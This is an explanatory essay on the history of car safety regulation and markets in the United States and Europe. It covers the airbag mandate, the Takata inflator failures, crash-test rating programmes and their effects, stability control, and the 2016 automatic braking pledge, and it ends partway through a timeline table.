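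The results of other surveys depended mostly on how companies asked the question. Chrysler gave 270 couples a list that included many disadvantages of airbags and few of belts, and 3% preferred airbags. In 1971, GM showed 630 car buyers films of the devices in action, and about half preferred airbags, but GM did not publish that result for years.

### Repeal, the Supreme Court and the 1984 compromise

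The government kept changing the deadline for automatic protection:

| Decision | When carmakers had to comply |
|---|---|
| March 1971 | August 1973 |
| October 1971 | August 1975 |
| 1975 | August 1976 |
| December 1976 | No date; a trial of up to 500,000 cars instead |
| 1977 | Large cars from the 1982 model year, all cars by 1984 |
| April 1981 | Large cars from September 1982 |
| October 1981 | Rule repealed |
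| July 1984 | 10% of cars from September 1986, all from September 1989 |

The 1977 rule let companies choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in 99% of them, mostly belts that people could detach and leave off. According to Nader in *Is GM Full of Hot Air?*, GM had promised airbags in its large 1982 cars, then withdrew the promise by telephone. The Reagan administration, which wanted to help a struggling industry, repealed the rule. NHTSA reasoned that the detachable belts might save few lives and would cost about $1 billion.

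State Farm, another insurer, sued. Insurers pay for injuries, so they had a financial reason to want airbags even when car buyers did not. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for State Farm. Justice White (1983) wrote in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* that if detachable belts were the problem, the obvious remedy was to require airbags, and that NHTSA had not written a single sentence about that option. All nine justices agreed on this point. A five-to-four majority also found that the agency had dismissed the benefits of detachable belts too quickly. The Court made the agency reconsider and give proper reasons, but it did not order anyone to fit airbags.

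The new Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, brought the rule back in 1984 but would cancel it if states with strict belt laws covered two-thirds of the population by April 1989. She also encouraged airbags by counting each car that had one as one and a half cars during the first years. A company that built a million cars in the first year could meet its 10% quota with 100,000 automatic-belt cars or about 67,000 airbag cars.

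Carmakers then paid for a national campaign for belt laws, hoping to escape the rule. Insurers and safety groups also wanted belt laws, but lobbied for versions that fell short of Dole's conditions. New Jersey's law, for example, set a maximum fine of $20, but the conditions required at least $25. As a result of the lobbying, many states passed belt laws and the airbag rule stayed in force. Belt use by drivers in NHTSA's 19-city survey rose from 14% in 1984 to 51% in 1991. It might have risen further if most of the laws had let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

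### Why buyers wanted airbags this time

Mercedes-Benz was selling all its optional driver airbags by mid-1984 and made them standard on every model for 1986. Its customers could afford them. Ford's experience with cheaper cars was much like GM's. Ford offered a driver airbag on the Tempo and Topaz for $815 and had sold 749 by February 1987. Dealers had to order the cars specially and seemed unenthusiastic. Ford's chief executive wrote to all of them, and the company temporarily cut the price to $295.

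Surveys did not show much change in demand either. In 1975, about a third of GM's Oldsmobile buyers were interested in airbags at $100. In a national poll for NHTSA in 1986, about a third of people said they would pay as much for an airbag as for a car stereo with a cassette player, which was roughly what the government expected airbags to cost.

The companies' alternatives to airbags had changed more. Dole's rule required automatic restraints in every car by the 1990 model year. Ford's motorised belts added $150 to the cost of a car, and most people in the 1986 poll preferred ordinary belts to automatic ones. A company that installed airbags instead now had to recover only the extra cost. Ford had also concluded that injured customers would keep suing it unless its cars restrained them. It asked NHTSA to let a driver airbag count as full compliance for several more years while it worked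 on passenger airbags. IIHS supported the request, and NHTSA agreed in 1987.

Chrysler moved first among the large American companies, and in 1988 it began making driver airbags standard on six car lines. Iacocca, who now ran the company, had attacked airbags for years and had said in 1972 that safety doesn't sell, according to Stars and Stripes (1990). Chrysler's advertisements used his reputation as an opponent of airbags, with the headline "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" A month after Chrysler's announcement, Ford said it would put airbags on both sides of the 1989 Lincoln Continental.

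In March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away. Chrysler built a television campaign around the crash. According to CNNMoney's *1989 Chrysler Le Baron Convertible* (2009), news reports about it helped convince Americans that airbags were essential. Helen Petrauskas, a Ford executive, thought survivors' stories created more demand than any company's marketing. Such stories could not have spread in the 1970s, when GM's whole airbag fleet had produced only a few dozen deployments by 1975. Stars and Stripes adds that airbags had become cheaper and more reliable, and that the campaign against drunk driving had made the public more concerned about road safety.

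The result was a race to the top. Carmakers sold about 500,000 cars with driver airbags in the 1989 model year and 2.3 million in the next. By 1994 airbags were in 91% of car models, and GM was at a disadvantage because 44% of its car lines still lacked one for the front passenger. Congress had passed a law in December 1991 requiring airbags for both the driver and the front passenger, but most of its deadlines were still to come. The law probably made the most difference to light trucks, only 18% of which had passenger airbags in 1995.

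Airbags also spread in Europe, where no government required them. But European buyers were partly responding to American experience, which American carmakers had gained under a rule. Without that rule, Chrysler and Ford might have waited much longer to put airbags in ordinary cars.

### Children and small adults

An airbag leaves its housing fast enough to kill someone very close to it. Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt* explains that passengers without belts slide forward when a driver brakes before a crash, and that the bag or its cover then hits them in the face or body. Small drivers who sit near the wheel are also at risk.

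Carmakers had known of the danger for decades. In 1972 researchers working for GM reported that airbags could seriously injure or kill baboons placed close to them. GM engineers said the same year that slower inflation had given good results with child dummies. IIHS thought the risk was small. In 1975 it observed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping centres and found 123 (2.7%) in positions where an inflating bag would hit them early. But 2.7% would be many children once millions of cars had airbags. In 1986 Ford still listed children as an unsolved problem for passenger airbags, and two leading consumer advocates accused it of exaggerating. The companies had often used such problems to argue for delay, which made this warning easier to dismiss.

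The danger was worse because American airbags were originally meant to protect an adult without a belt in a 30 mph crash, so they had to be large and inflate forcefully. Many European bags were 30 to 50% smaller because almost everyone in the main markets wore belts. Small studies of European crashes found none of the serious problems seen in the United States, although the smaller bags may protect people less. American regulators allowed less powerful airbags in 1997, and safety groups and carmakers urged parents to put children in the back seat.

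NHTSA estimates that front airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States from 1987 to 2017. It also attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to front airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, mostly in vehicles built before 1998. Some of those killed were children who would otherwise have survived.

### Takata's cheap inflators

Once every car needed airbags, suppliers competed to make them cheaply. Takata, a Japanese seat belt maker, had at first thought the business too risky. According to *Takata's deadly air bags* (Klayman, Kubota and colleagues, 2012), the company's head told a Honda engineer in the 1980s that Takata could not cross such a dangerous bridge, but he later changed his mind.

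From the mid-1990s, Takata's inflators used tetrazole to produce gas. The compound was expensive and reduced the company's profits as competition increased, a former Takata engineer, Mark Lillie, told the New York Times in an article quoted by Chemjobber (2014). *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag* (Anchorage Daily News, 2016) reports that an explosion had also forced Takata to buy inflators from competitors and fly them to carmakers. By about 1999, Takata had switched to ammonium nitrate, which was much cheaper. Changes in temperature and moisture can make this propellant crumble. The pieces then burn too quickly, and the pressure bursts the metal inflator and fires fragments at the people in the car.

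In the late 1990s GM asked its existing airbag supplier, Autoliv, to match Takata's price or risk losing business, according to Tabuchi's *Takata's road to a deadly crisis*. Takata's airbag modules were about 30% cheaper. Autoliv's scientists tested a Takata inflator, and it blew apart. Autoliv refused to copy the design. It also warned GM, which bought from Takata anyway, according to Autoblog (2016).

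This account comes largely from people who worked for Takata's rival, and GM may have discounted a warning from a supplier that wanted to keep its contract. But Lillie had raised similar concerns inside Takata, and GM could have repeated the test. Former employees also said that Takata hid bad test results (Geier, 2014, *Takata hid bad airbag tests, former employees say*).

Nineteen carmakers used Takata's inflators. bad.technology's *Takata Airbag Inflators Spray Shrapnel at Drivers* gives an unofficial count of at least 27 deaths and more than 400 injuries worldwide. The recall became the largest in the industry's history, and Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017. In 2016 Senator Bill Nelson complained that some replacement inflators still contained ammonium nitrate (Fortune, 2016).

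Competition worked differently here because drivers could see whether a car had an airbag but not what was inside the inflator. Tests on new cars would not reveal a propellant that became dangerous after years of heat and humidity. Carmakers were the only customers who could check, and accepting the cheaper design saved them money on every airbag. Autoliv's caution protected its own customers but could not stop GM from buying elsewhere.

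## Crash-test ratings: making safety something buyers can compare

A buyer can check whether a car has airbags, but not how well its body will hold up in a crash. Crash-test ratings provide some of that information. A testing organization crashes the car under standard conditions, measures the forces on the dummies inside, and publishes a score that buyers can compare across cars. In the earlier example, both carmakers fitted the safety device once buyers could see it. Ratings can have the same effect without a law, if buyers pay attention to them and the tests resemble real crashes.

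### Three testing programmes

A 1972 law required the US government to tell buyers how well different cars protect the people inside. NHTSA first ran tests for this purpose on 1979 models, according to GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Enhance NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2005), a review by Congress's auditors. NHTSA crashed each car into a rigid wall at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the test in the federal safety standard. Crash energy rises with the square of the speed, so the faster test involved 36% more energy, which made differences between cars easier to see. A car that meets the federal standards can be sold however low its rating.

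At first, NHTSA published the raw injury measurements, which few buyers could interpret. In 1994 it began converting them into stars. Five stars in the frontal test meant a person wearing a seat belt had at most a 10% chance of a serious head or chest injury, and one star meant 46% or more. The agency buys its test cars from ordinary dealers, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially strengthened one.

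When a car hits a wall squarely, its whole front absorbs the energy and the people inside stop very abruptly, so the result depends heavily on the belts and airbags. In an offset crash, only part of the front absorbs the energy, so the structure around the driver is more likely to collapse. IIHS, the insurers' institute, began rating cars in an offset test in 1995, and most did poorly, according to Jalopnik's *Here's How IIHS Crash Tests Have Evolved Over Almost 30 Years*. Euro NCAP, the European programme, published its first results in 1997.

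| | NHTSA | IIHS | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | 1979 models | 1995 | February 1997 |
| Funding | US government | Insurers | Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups |
| Original frontal test | Full width, rigid wall, 35 mph | 40% of the width, deformable barrier, 40 mph | Offset, deformable barrier |
| Side test | From 1997 models | From 2003 | From the start |
| Pedestrian test | Not in the original programme | Not in the original programme | From the start |
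| Original scale | Injury measurements, later one to five stars | Good, Acceptable, Marginal, Poor | Up to four stars, later five |

### Euro NCAP's first year

Euro NCAP's first crash tests covered seven of the smallest cars on the European market, and it published the results on 4 February 1997. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four, cars from Fiat, Nissan, Vauxhall and Renault earned two, and the Rover 100 earned one. In the Rover's frontal crash, the dummy's head missed the airbag and struck the pillar beside the windscreen, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*.

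Carmakers attacked the tests, saying that a car would have to be built like a battering ram to pass and that four stars were impossible, according to *20 years of Euro NCAP* by the AA, a British motoring organisation and founding member of Euro NCAP. Five months later, Volvo's S40 was the only one of 13 family cars to earn four stars (Euro NCAP, 1997). More four-star cars soon followed.

Five months is too short to design a new car, so competition for stars had little to do with the S40's result. But the result did show that the carmakers' claim was wrong, much as California had disproved a similar claim in 1964 by approving exhaust controls from outside suppliers. Competition for stars came later, after Euro NCAP added a fifth. The Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars in 2001, and Matthew Avery, who has worked with the programme since it began, told What Car? that manufacturers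 then started competing for five-star ratings.

Rover stopped selling the 100 about six months after the results. Sales had collapsed, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, and What Car? also blames the rating. The car was an old design, based on the 1980 Austin Metro, so Rover might have dropped it soon anyway. But the rating seems to have led Rover to drop it earlier, even though it was legal to sell.

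### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

Death rates alone cannot answer this question, because some cars attract dangerous drivers. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, largely avoided this problem by comparing the two cars in the same crash. Once two cars collide head-on, each driver's earlier care makes little difference to who survives. He found 396 such collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models or very similar ones.

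Kahane calculated how many drivers he would expect to die, given the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes. In 125 of the collisions, the dummy's chest had decelerated at more than 56 g in one car's crash test but not in the other's. In the worse-scoring cars, 80 drivers died, 17% more than the 68.2 expected. In the better-scoring cars, 74 died, 5% fewer than the 77.6 expected. After adjusting for weight, age and sex, the risk of death was therefore 19% lower in the better-scoring cars. With scores that combined head, chest and leg injuries, the difference was 20 to 25%.

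GAO's 1995 review *Highway Safety* also found a statistical link between the test results and death rates. But it questioned whether repeated tests of the same model would give consistent scores, and warned that the results applied only to frontal crashes.

Lie and Tingvall's *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (2002) made a similar comparison using Swedish police reports on two-car crashes. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers badly hurt or killed in cars with that rating by the number in the other cars. The result was 0.61 for three-star cars (127 ÷ 208) and 0.92 for two-star cars (135 ÷ 146). They concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating.

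Weight explains some of that gap, because the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star cars. In the paper's weight-adjusted figures, severe and fatal injuries were 16% less likely in three-star cars and 21% less likely in four-star cars than in two-star cars. The data included only 59 cases involving four-star cars, and minor injuries were no less likely in higher-rated cars. Lie and Tingvall also warn that a car designed only to score well might do badly in real crashes.

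IIHS ratings show larger differences in some studies. In *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, Farmer (2005) estimated that in head-on crashes between rated cars, the odds of the driver dying were 74% lower in a car rated Good than in one rated Poor. The plausible range was very wide, from 28% to 91%. IIHS now gives a figure of 46% for head-on crashes between similar vehicles. Work Truck reports that IIHS also found that drivers of cars rated Good in its side test were 70% less likely to die in left-side crashes than drivers of cars rated Poor.

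NHTSA and IIHS were evaluating their own tests, but their findings point in the same direction as the Swedish one. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) raises a more serious objection. Careful drivers may choose highly rated cars, and comparing two cars in the same crash may not fully remove the effect of their driving. The faster car, for example, may go on to hit something else. This could make the ratings look more accurate than they are.

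Even if crash-test ratings are accurate, they may not be why cars improved. Kahane found that drivers' risk of dying in a head-on crash fell by 24% between the 1979–82 and 1987–91 models, and test scores improved at almost the same rate. He did not claim that publishing the scores caused the improvement. Carmakers were also responding to belt laws, lawsuits and the airbag rule.

The conference paper *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) tried to isolate the effect of the IIHS programme. Carmakers substantially redesigned an unusually large number of models in 1995, the year the ratings began, which suggests that they were preparing for the test. Among cars redesigned before 1995, newer designs protected drivers no better than older ones, but among those redesigned afterwards, newer designs did better both in the test and on the road. The paper estimates that this trend cut driver deaths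 in head-on crashes by 10% between 1991 and 2011, about a fifth of the total fall. The analysis adjusts for airbags and belt use, but some of the improvement may still have other causes, since the airbag mandate was taking effect in the same years.

### Do ratings sell cars?

When Ford ran its Lifeguard campaign in 1956, customers had to rely on the company's word and the pictures it chose to judge how safe its cars were. Forty years later, Ford was advertising safety again, this time with a government crash-test score. According to WardsAuto, its advertisements for the five-star Windstar minivan revived the model's sales. Toyota then ran advertisements showing its own crashed minivan, and Honda prepared to follow.

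*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) provides the best estimate of the effect on sales. Each year IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick award to cars that do well across its tests, but those cars may also sell well for other reasons. To separate out the award's effect, Duong and Scott used yearly changes in its rules. In 2018, for example, a car needed at least an Acceptable score on one test that had not counted in 2017, so a car with the same results could win the award in 2017 and miss it in 2018. They compared cars with similar test results, using Texas registrations from 2014 to 2019, and found that the award raised a model's sales by about 11%. That would raise a typical model's market share from 0.6% to almost 0.67%. Some of the increase probably comes from dealers and carmakers advertising the award.

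Other evidence is less encouraging. In *Crash Test Dummies?*, Pruitt and Hoffer (2004) found that broadcasts of IIHS tests on the television programme Dateline NBC affected neither market shares nor carmakers' share prices. They suggest that the way the programme presented the tests may be one reason. An award that a carmaker can advertise all year may influence more buyers than a single broadcast.

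IIHS surveyed dealers after the first results of a new test in 2012 and 2013 (*Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*). Dealers reported selling 41% more Volvo S60s and 14% more Subaru Foresters in the week after good results than in the week before. Sales of the Jeep Patriot, which did badly, fell by only 2%. One week of figures from dealers who chose to give them is weak evidence, but the Jeep result suggests that a bad rating does not always hurt a car's sales as much as it hurt the Rover's.

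There is less evidence about prices. Duong and Scott note that carmakers publish their list prices before IIHS announces the awards, so the immediate benefit to a winner is more likely to be extra sales than a higher list price.

### Designing to the test

Publishing a score gives carmakers a reason to improve what the test measures, but possibly nothing else. By 2012 nearly every car earned a Good rating in the 1995 offset test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS therefore added a small-overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. This imitates a front corner striking a tree, a pole or another car. In such a crash, the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs energy.

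Carmakers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a Good rating. But IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers took seven small SUVs with Good ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side:

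| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side | Was the structure much weaker on the passenger's side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good | No |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable | No |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable | No |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable | Yes |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal | Yes |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal | Yes |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor | Yes |

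Six of the seven scored worse on the passenger's side, but only four had a clearly weaker structure there. The Encore was equally strong on both sides and lost marks because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. The CR-V's small difference could have been chance. The differences in the other four were serious. On the passenger's side, the RAV4's structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door came open. On the Rogue, the pillar holding the door hinges tore off.

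IIHS shares some responsibility because it had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. Protecting drivers first made sense, but Ford's later changes to the Escape are harder to defend. According to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018), Ford strengthened the driver's side for the 2017 model year but not the passenger's side, and the car rated Poor in the passenger test.

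Not every carmaker did this. *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (The Truth About Cars, 2017) reports that none of the midsize cars IIHS tested in 2017 had a Poor or Marginal structure on the passenger's side. IIHS also ran the older offset test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the right-hand side of the car, so a model sold worldwide needs to be strong on both sides. But only IIHS was running the small-overlap test.

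### Changing the tests

IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017, which gave carmakers a reason to close the gap. Its other tests have followed a similar cycle. When the institute introduced its side test in 2003, only about one model in five earned a Good rating, according to *IIHS Toughens Up Crash Tests; Many SUVs Fail*. In 2021 it tried a tougher version on 20 small SUVs, all rated Good in the old one, and only one earned Good again. The next spring, 10 of 18 midsize SUVs earned Good in the new test, as IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* (2022) reports.

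The 1995 offset test used a single dummy, in the driver's seat, and carmakers spent more than two decades improving the front seats for it. When IIHS revised the test to include the back seat, only two of 15 small SUVs protected the rear passenger well enough for a Good rating, according to *Revised Crash Test Highlights SUVs' Lagging Rear Passenger Protection*. IIHS retired the original test after 2024, so a model can no longer earn a Good offset rating by protecting the driver alone.

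The US government programme has changed more slowly. By 2004, more than 95% of NHTSA's new frontal and side tests produced four or five stars, which left buyers with little to compare. Some of those stars were misleading. IIHS had rated 27 vehicles Poor in its side test, mostly because they lacked side airbags, but NHTSA had given 21 of them four or five stars. IIHS used a barrier as high as the front of an SUV, while NHTSA used a lower one and left head injuries out of its star ratings. NHTSA toughened its ratings in 2010, but by 2019 most vehicles again had high scores, a problem that the Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) calls "starflation".

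This is partly because IIHS can change a test whenever it likes, while NHTSA generally asks for public comments first. NHTSA's policy has also been to revise the legal standards before the ratings. Its process is slower, but it gives carmakers time to prepare and a chance to object to a badly designed test. Manufacturers in Europe and Australia complained to GAO that they sometimes had only six months' notice of a change in scoring, far less than they need to redesign a car.

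A more detailed score might reduce the need for new tests. A carmaker gains nothing from improving a car that already has the top rating, because buyers will not see the difference. Liu and colleagues simulated replacing the few broad grades with a continuous score, and estimated that buyers would choose safer cars and US road deaths would fall by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year. The simulation does not show how carmakers would respond. Some now make an extra effort to reach the next grade, and they might do less if every small improvement counted equally.

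Ratings can also prepare an industry for a mandate. NHTSA raised the speed of the frontal test in its legal standard from 30 to 35 mph, phased in from September 2007. Carmakers had already been designing for the 35 mph rating test for years, so the change required a level of protection that was already common. It also meant that the old rating added little to what the law required.

### People the ratings leave out

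Early ratings did little for pedestrians. None of the first seven cars that Euro NCAP tested scored more than two stars out of four for pedestrian protection, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Volvo's four-star S40 met the proposed legal limits at only three of the 18 points tested on its bonnet and bumper. Euro NCAP published the pedestrian score separately, so buyers who cared only about their own safety could ignore it. Euro NCAP has since made pedestrian protection part of a car's overall rating, which gives carmakers a reason to protect people who are not their customers.

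Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues found in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP* that pedestrians in Sweden hit by two-star cars had a 17 to 38% lower risk of permanent impairment than those hit by one-star cars. The difference was largest for the most serious impairments.

The frontal ratings from NHTSA and IIHS also leave out harm to people in other cars. The tests crash each car into a fixed barrier, which is like hitting another car of the same weight. The ratings therefore don't reflect that a heavier car protects its own occupants better but puts people in other cars at greater risk. This means a five-star small car is not as safe as a five-star SUV. Duong and Scott cite earlier research which found that an extra 1,000 pounds of weight raises the risk of death in the other car by up to 47%.

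Including weight in the ratings would correct that mistake but could make the roads more dangerous. Duong and Scott estimate that if ratings rewarded weight, buyers would choose a next car about 7 pounds heavier for every 100 pounds that the average car gained. Each buyer would be safer, but people in older and lighter cars would face more risk. They put the immediate cost in deaths at up to $215 million and conclude that leaving weight out is better for society. A rating can instead penalise cars for the damage they would do to others, as Euro NCAP's has done since 2020, but buyers have less reason to care about that part of the score.

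Ratings also depend on someone paying for the tests. Governments, insurers and motoring clubs paid for the programmes in the United States, Europe, Australia and Japan that GAO reviewed in 2005. In a country with no programme, a carmaker could leave out equipment that it fitted to the same model in Europe, and buyers had no local score that would show the difference.

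## Stability control and automatic braking: market, pledge and mandate compared

Belts and airbags protect people during a crash, but electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking are meant to prevent the crash by applying the brakes without waiting for the driver. Both systems first appeared on expensive cars and later reached almost every new car in the United States. A mandate completed the spread of stability control, while carmakers made a voluntary public commitment to fit automatic braking.

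### How stability control stops a skid

If a driver takes a bend too fast, the rear tyres may slide outwards and make the car spin, or the front tyres may slide and make it carry straight on. Stability control compares the car's movement with the driver's steering and corrects any difference by braking a single wheel.

The basic calculation of how fast a car should be turning appears in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the rule that made stability control compulsory in the United States. Sensors measure the car's speed, *v*, and its sideways acceleration, *a*. On a circular path of radius *r*, *a* = *v*²/*r*, so the computer can work out the radius and then the expected turning rate, *v*/*r*. At 20 metres per second (45 mph) and a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the radius is 400/5 =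 80 metres, and the car should turn through 20/80 = 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees, each second.

Another sensor measures how fast the car is actually turning. If it reads 20 degrees per second in a left-hand bend, the rear is starting to slide out. The computer brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the nose back to the right. If the car is turning more slowly than the steering calls for, the computer brakes the left rear wheel and pulls the nose to the left. It also cuts engine power.

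Stability control can turn the car by braking one wheel, even when the tyres are near the limit of their grip and steering has little effect. It cannot create grip, so a car going much too fast will still slide off the road, and it does not help a driver who falls asleep.

### The Mercedes that rolled over

Mercedes-Benz and the German parts supplier Bosch launched stability control in 1995 on a large coupé. Two years later Mercedes introduced the A-Class, a small, tall car, without stability control. On 21 October 1997, an A-Class rolled over in a test by the Swedish magazine Teknikens Värld when it swerved sharply, as if to avoid a moose.

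Mercedes at first played down the problem, then promised to fit stability control, and in November stopped deliveries. In *Cars* (The Independent, 1997), Burrell quoted one motoring journalist who expected the company to lose its reputation for safety and another who thought it had over-reacted to an extreme test. *Autos must pass many moose tests* (Automotive News Europe, 1997) reported that the car rolled over in one other test and ran on two wheels in three, but passed at least four without stability control.

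From February 1998 every new A-Class had stability control. Mercedes-Benz's *The test that changed everything* adds that the company fitted it free to the 18,000 cars it had already delivered, and extended it to all its model series from 1999. Mercedes credits the test with the system's breakthrough. That is fair for its own cars, since the company would have struggled to explain why a cheap model needed the system and a more expensive one did not. Other carmakers had not been embarrassed in this way. BMW made stability control standard across its American range by 2001, but only 10% of all 2003 models sold in the United States had it.

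### The evidence and the American mandate

The University of Iowa put 120 drivers in a realistic simulator and surprised them with a car backing into their lane, a bend that tightened and a gust of wind. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without stability control and in 6 of 179 runs with it.

Crash records supported the same conclusion. NHTSA's first study, in 2004, compared particular car models before and after they got stability control. NHTSA assumed that the system did not affect crashes with other vehicles, so it used those crashes as a baseline. The older cars had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and 19,444 crashes with other vehicles, or 7.6 single-vehicle crashes for every 100 crashes with other vehicles. The newer cars had 699 and 14,090, or 5.0 for every 100, 35% lower.

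A larger NHTSA study with a better basis for comparison found 35% fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes for cars and 67% fewer for SUVs. IIHS put the reduction at 56%. Most of the vehicles were luxury models, so the effect on cheap cars was less certain. The method also would not show whether drivers took more risks and had more crashes of every kind, as Peltzman's theory predicts. Still, the effect was large, and the simulator result does not depend on who bought which car.

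Buyers learned little about this benefit from ratings. NHTSA had rated cars' resistance to rolling over since 2001, and carmakers responded with wider, more stable SUVs. But the rating could not measure how well a stability control system kept a car on the road, which would prevent most rollovers. Stability control also cost $479 per vehicle, including the anti-lock brakes it depends on.

In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a standard to reduce rollovers. The agency issued it in April 2007, two years before the deadline. Carmakers had to fit stability control to 55% of the light vehicles they built in the year from September 2008, 75% the next year, 95% the year after, and all of them from September 2011. NHTSA had proposed 30, 60 and 90%, but raised the figures after reviewing companies' production plans. A European mandate began in November 2011.

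The American mandate extended stability control to all light vehicles after carmakers had already begun fitting it on their own. In the summer of 2006, they planned to fit it to 71% of light vehicles by the 2011 model year even without a rule (NHTSA, 2007). The agency expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it, and attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of those to the mandate. The mandate's share may be larger, because the companies submitted their plans after Congress had ordered a standard.

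The rule required no more than existing systems could do. Claybrook (2007), then president of the consumer group Public Citizen, complained in *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers* that the rule required less than carmakers were already installing and made them less likely to keep selling the better systems. NHTSA had no practical test for how well a system corrects a car that keeps going straight when the driver turns, but thought companies very unlikely to remove that ability just because nobody tested it.

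### The 2016 pledge on automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent collision ahead. It warns the driver, then applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. Stability control mostly prevents crashes that involve only the buyer's car. Automatic braking also protects the people in the car in front, so part of the benefit the buyer pays for goes to strangers.

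Only 4% of 2015 models had automatic braking, according to figures from a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, reported by Collision Repair Mag. In September 2015, NHTSA and IIHS challenged the industry to make it standard. After a series of meetings, 20 companies that together held more than 99% of the US market promised in March 2016 to do so.

The companies pledged to fit the system to virtually all vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds by September 2022, and to heavier ones, up to 10,000 pounds, by September 2025 (IIHS, 2016). "Virtually all" meant 95% of a year's production, and cars with manual gearboxes did not count until 2024.

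The pledge required only modest performance. A car had to slow by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. It could pass the faster test and still hit the target at 15 mph. Slowing by that much is still useful, because a 15 mph crash involves only 36% of the energy of a 25 mph crash. IIHS expected systems at this level to cut rear-end crashes by 40%. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* later reported reductions of 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models, many of which had better systems than the pledge required.

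Each company reported its own percentage every year and attested that its systems met the terms. IIHS and NHTSA published the results. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, helped monitor progress and separately counted the models that had the system as standard. The terms set no yearly targets and no penalty for failure.

### Who was early and who was late

The table gives the percentage of each company's lighter vehicles that had automatic braking, for production years ending in August. It shows 8 of the 20 companies.

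| Company | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Hyundai | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Ford | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Porsche | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
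| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| **Companies that had met the pledge** | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

No company missed the deadline, but GM, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati, Porsche and Kia met it only in the final year. Jaguar Land Rover's zeros are partly due to incomplete reporting. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) notes that automatic braking was standard on all the company's 2021 models, but the company had not reported that they met the pledge's terms.

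Progress was less even on heavier vehicles. By 2023 GM had equipped only 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds with automatic braking, compared with 78% at Ford, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). GM had still met the 2025 target early, because the target covers a company's whole production and most of GM's vehicles are lighter.

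### Did the pledge beat regulation?

The next table puts both systems on one US timeline. The 2018 and 2019 figures for automatic braking are rough estimates based on the number of equipped vehicles and total sales of about 17 million vehicles a year. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019) reports more than 9 million equipped vehicles in the latest year, about 30% more than the year before. The 2023 figure comes from PARTS's *2024 Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) and covers only the carmakers in that partnership.

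| Year | Stability control | Automatic braking | Ratings, pledge and mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | | | NHTSA starts rollover ratings |
| 2003 | 10% | | |
| 2005 | | | Congress orders a rollover standard |
| 2006 | 29% | | |
| 2007 | | | NHTSA issues the stability control mandate |
| 2009 | At least 55% | | First year of the mandate |
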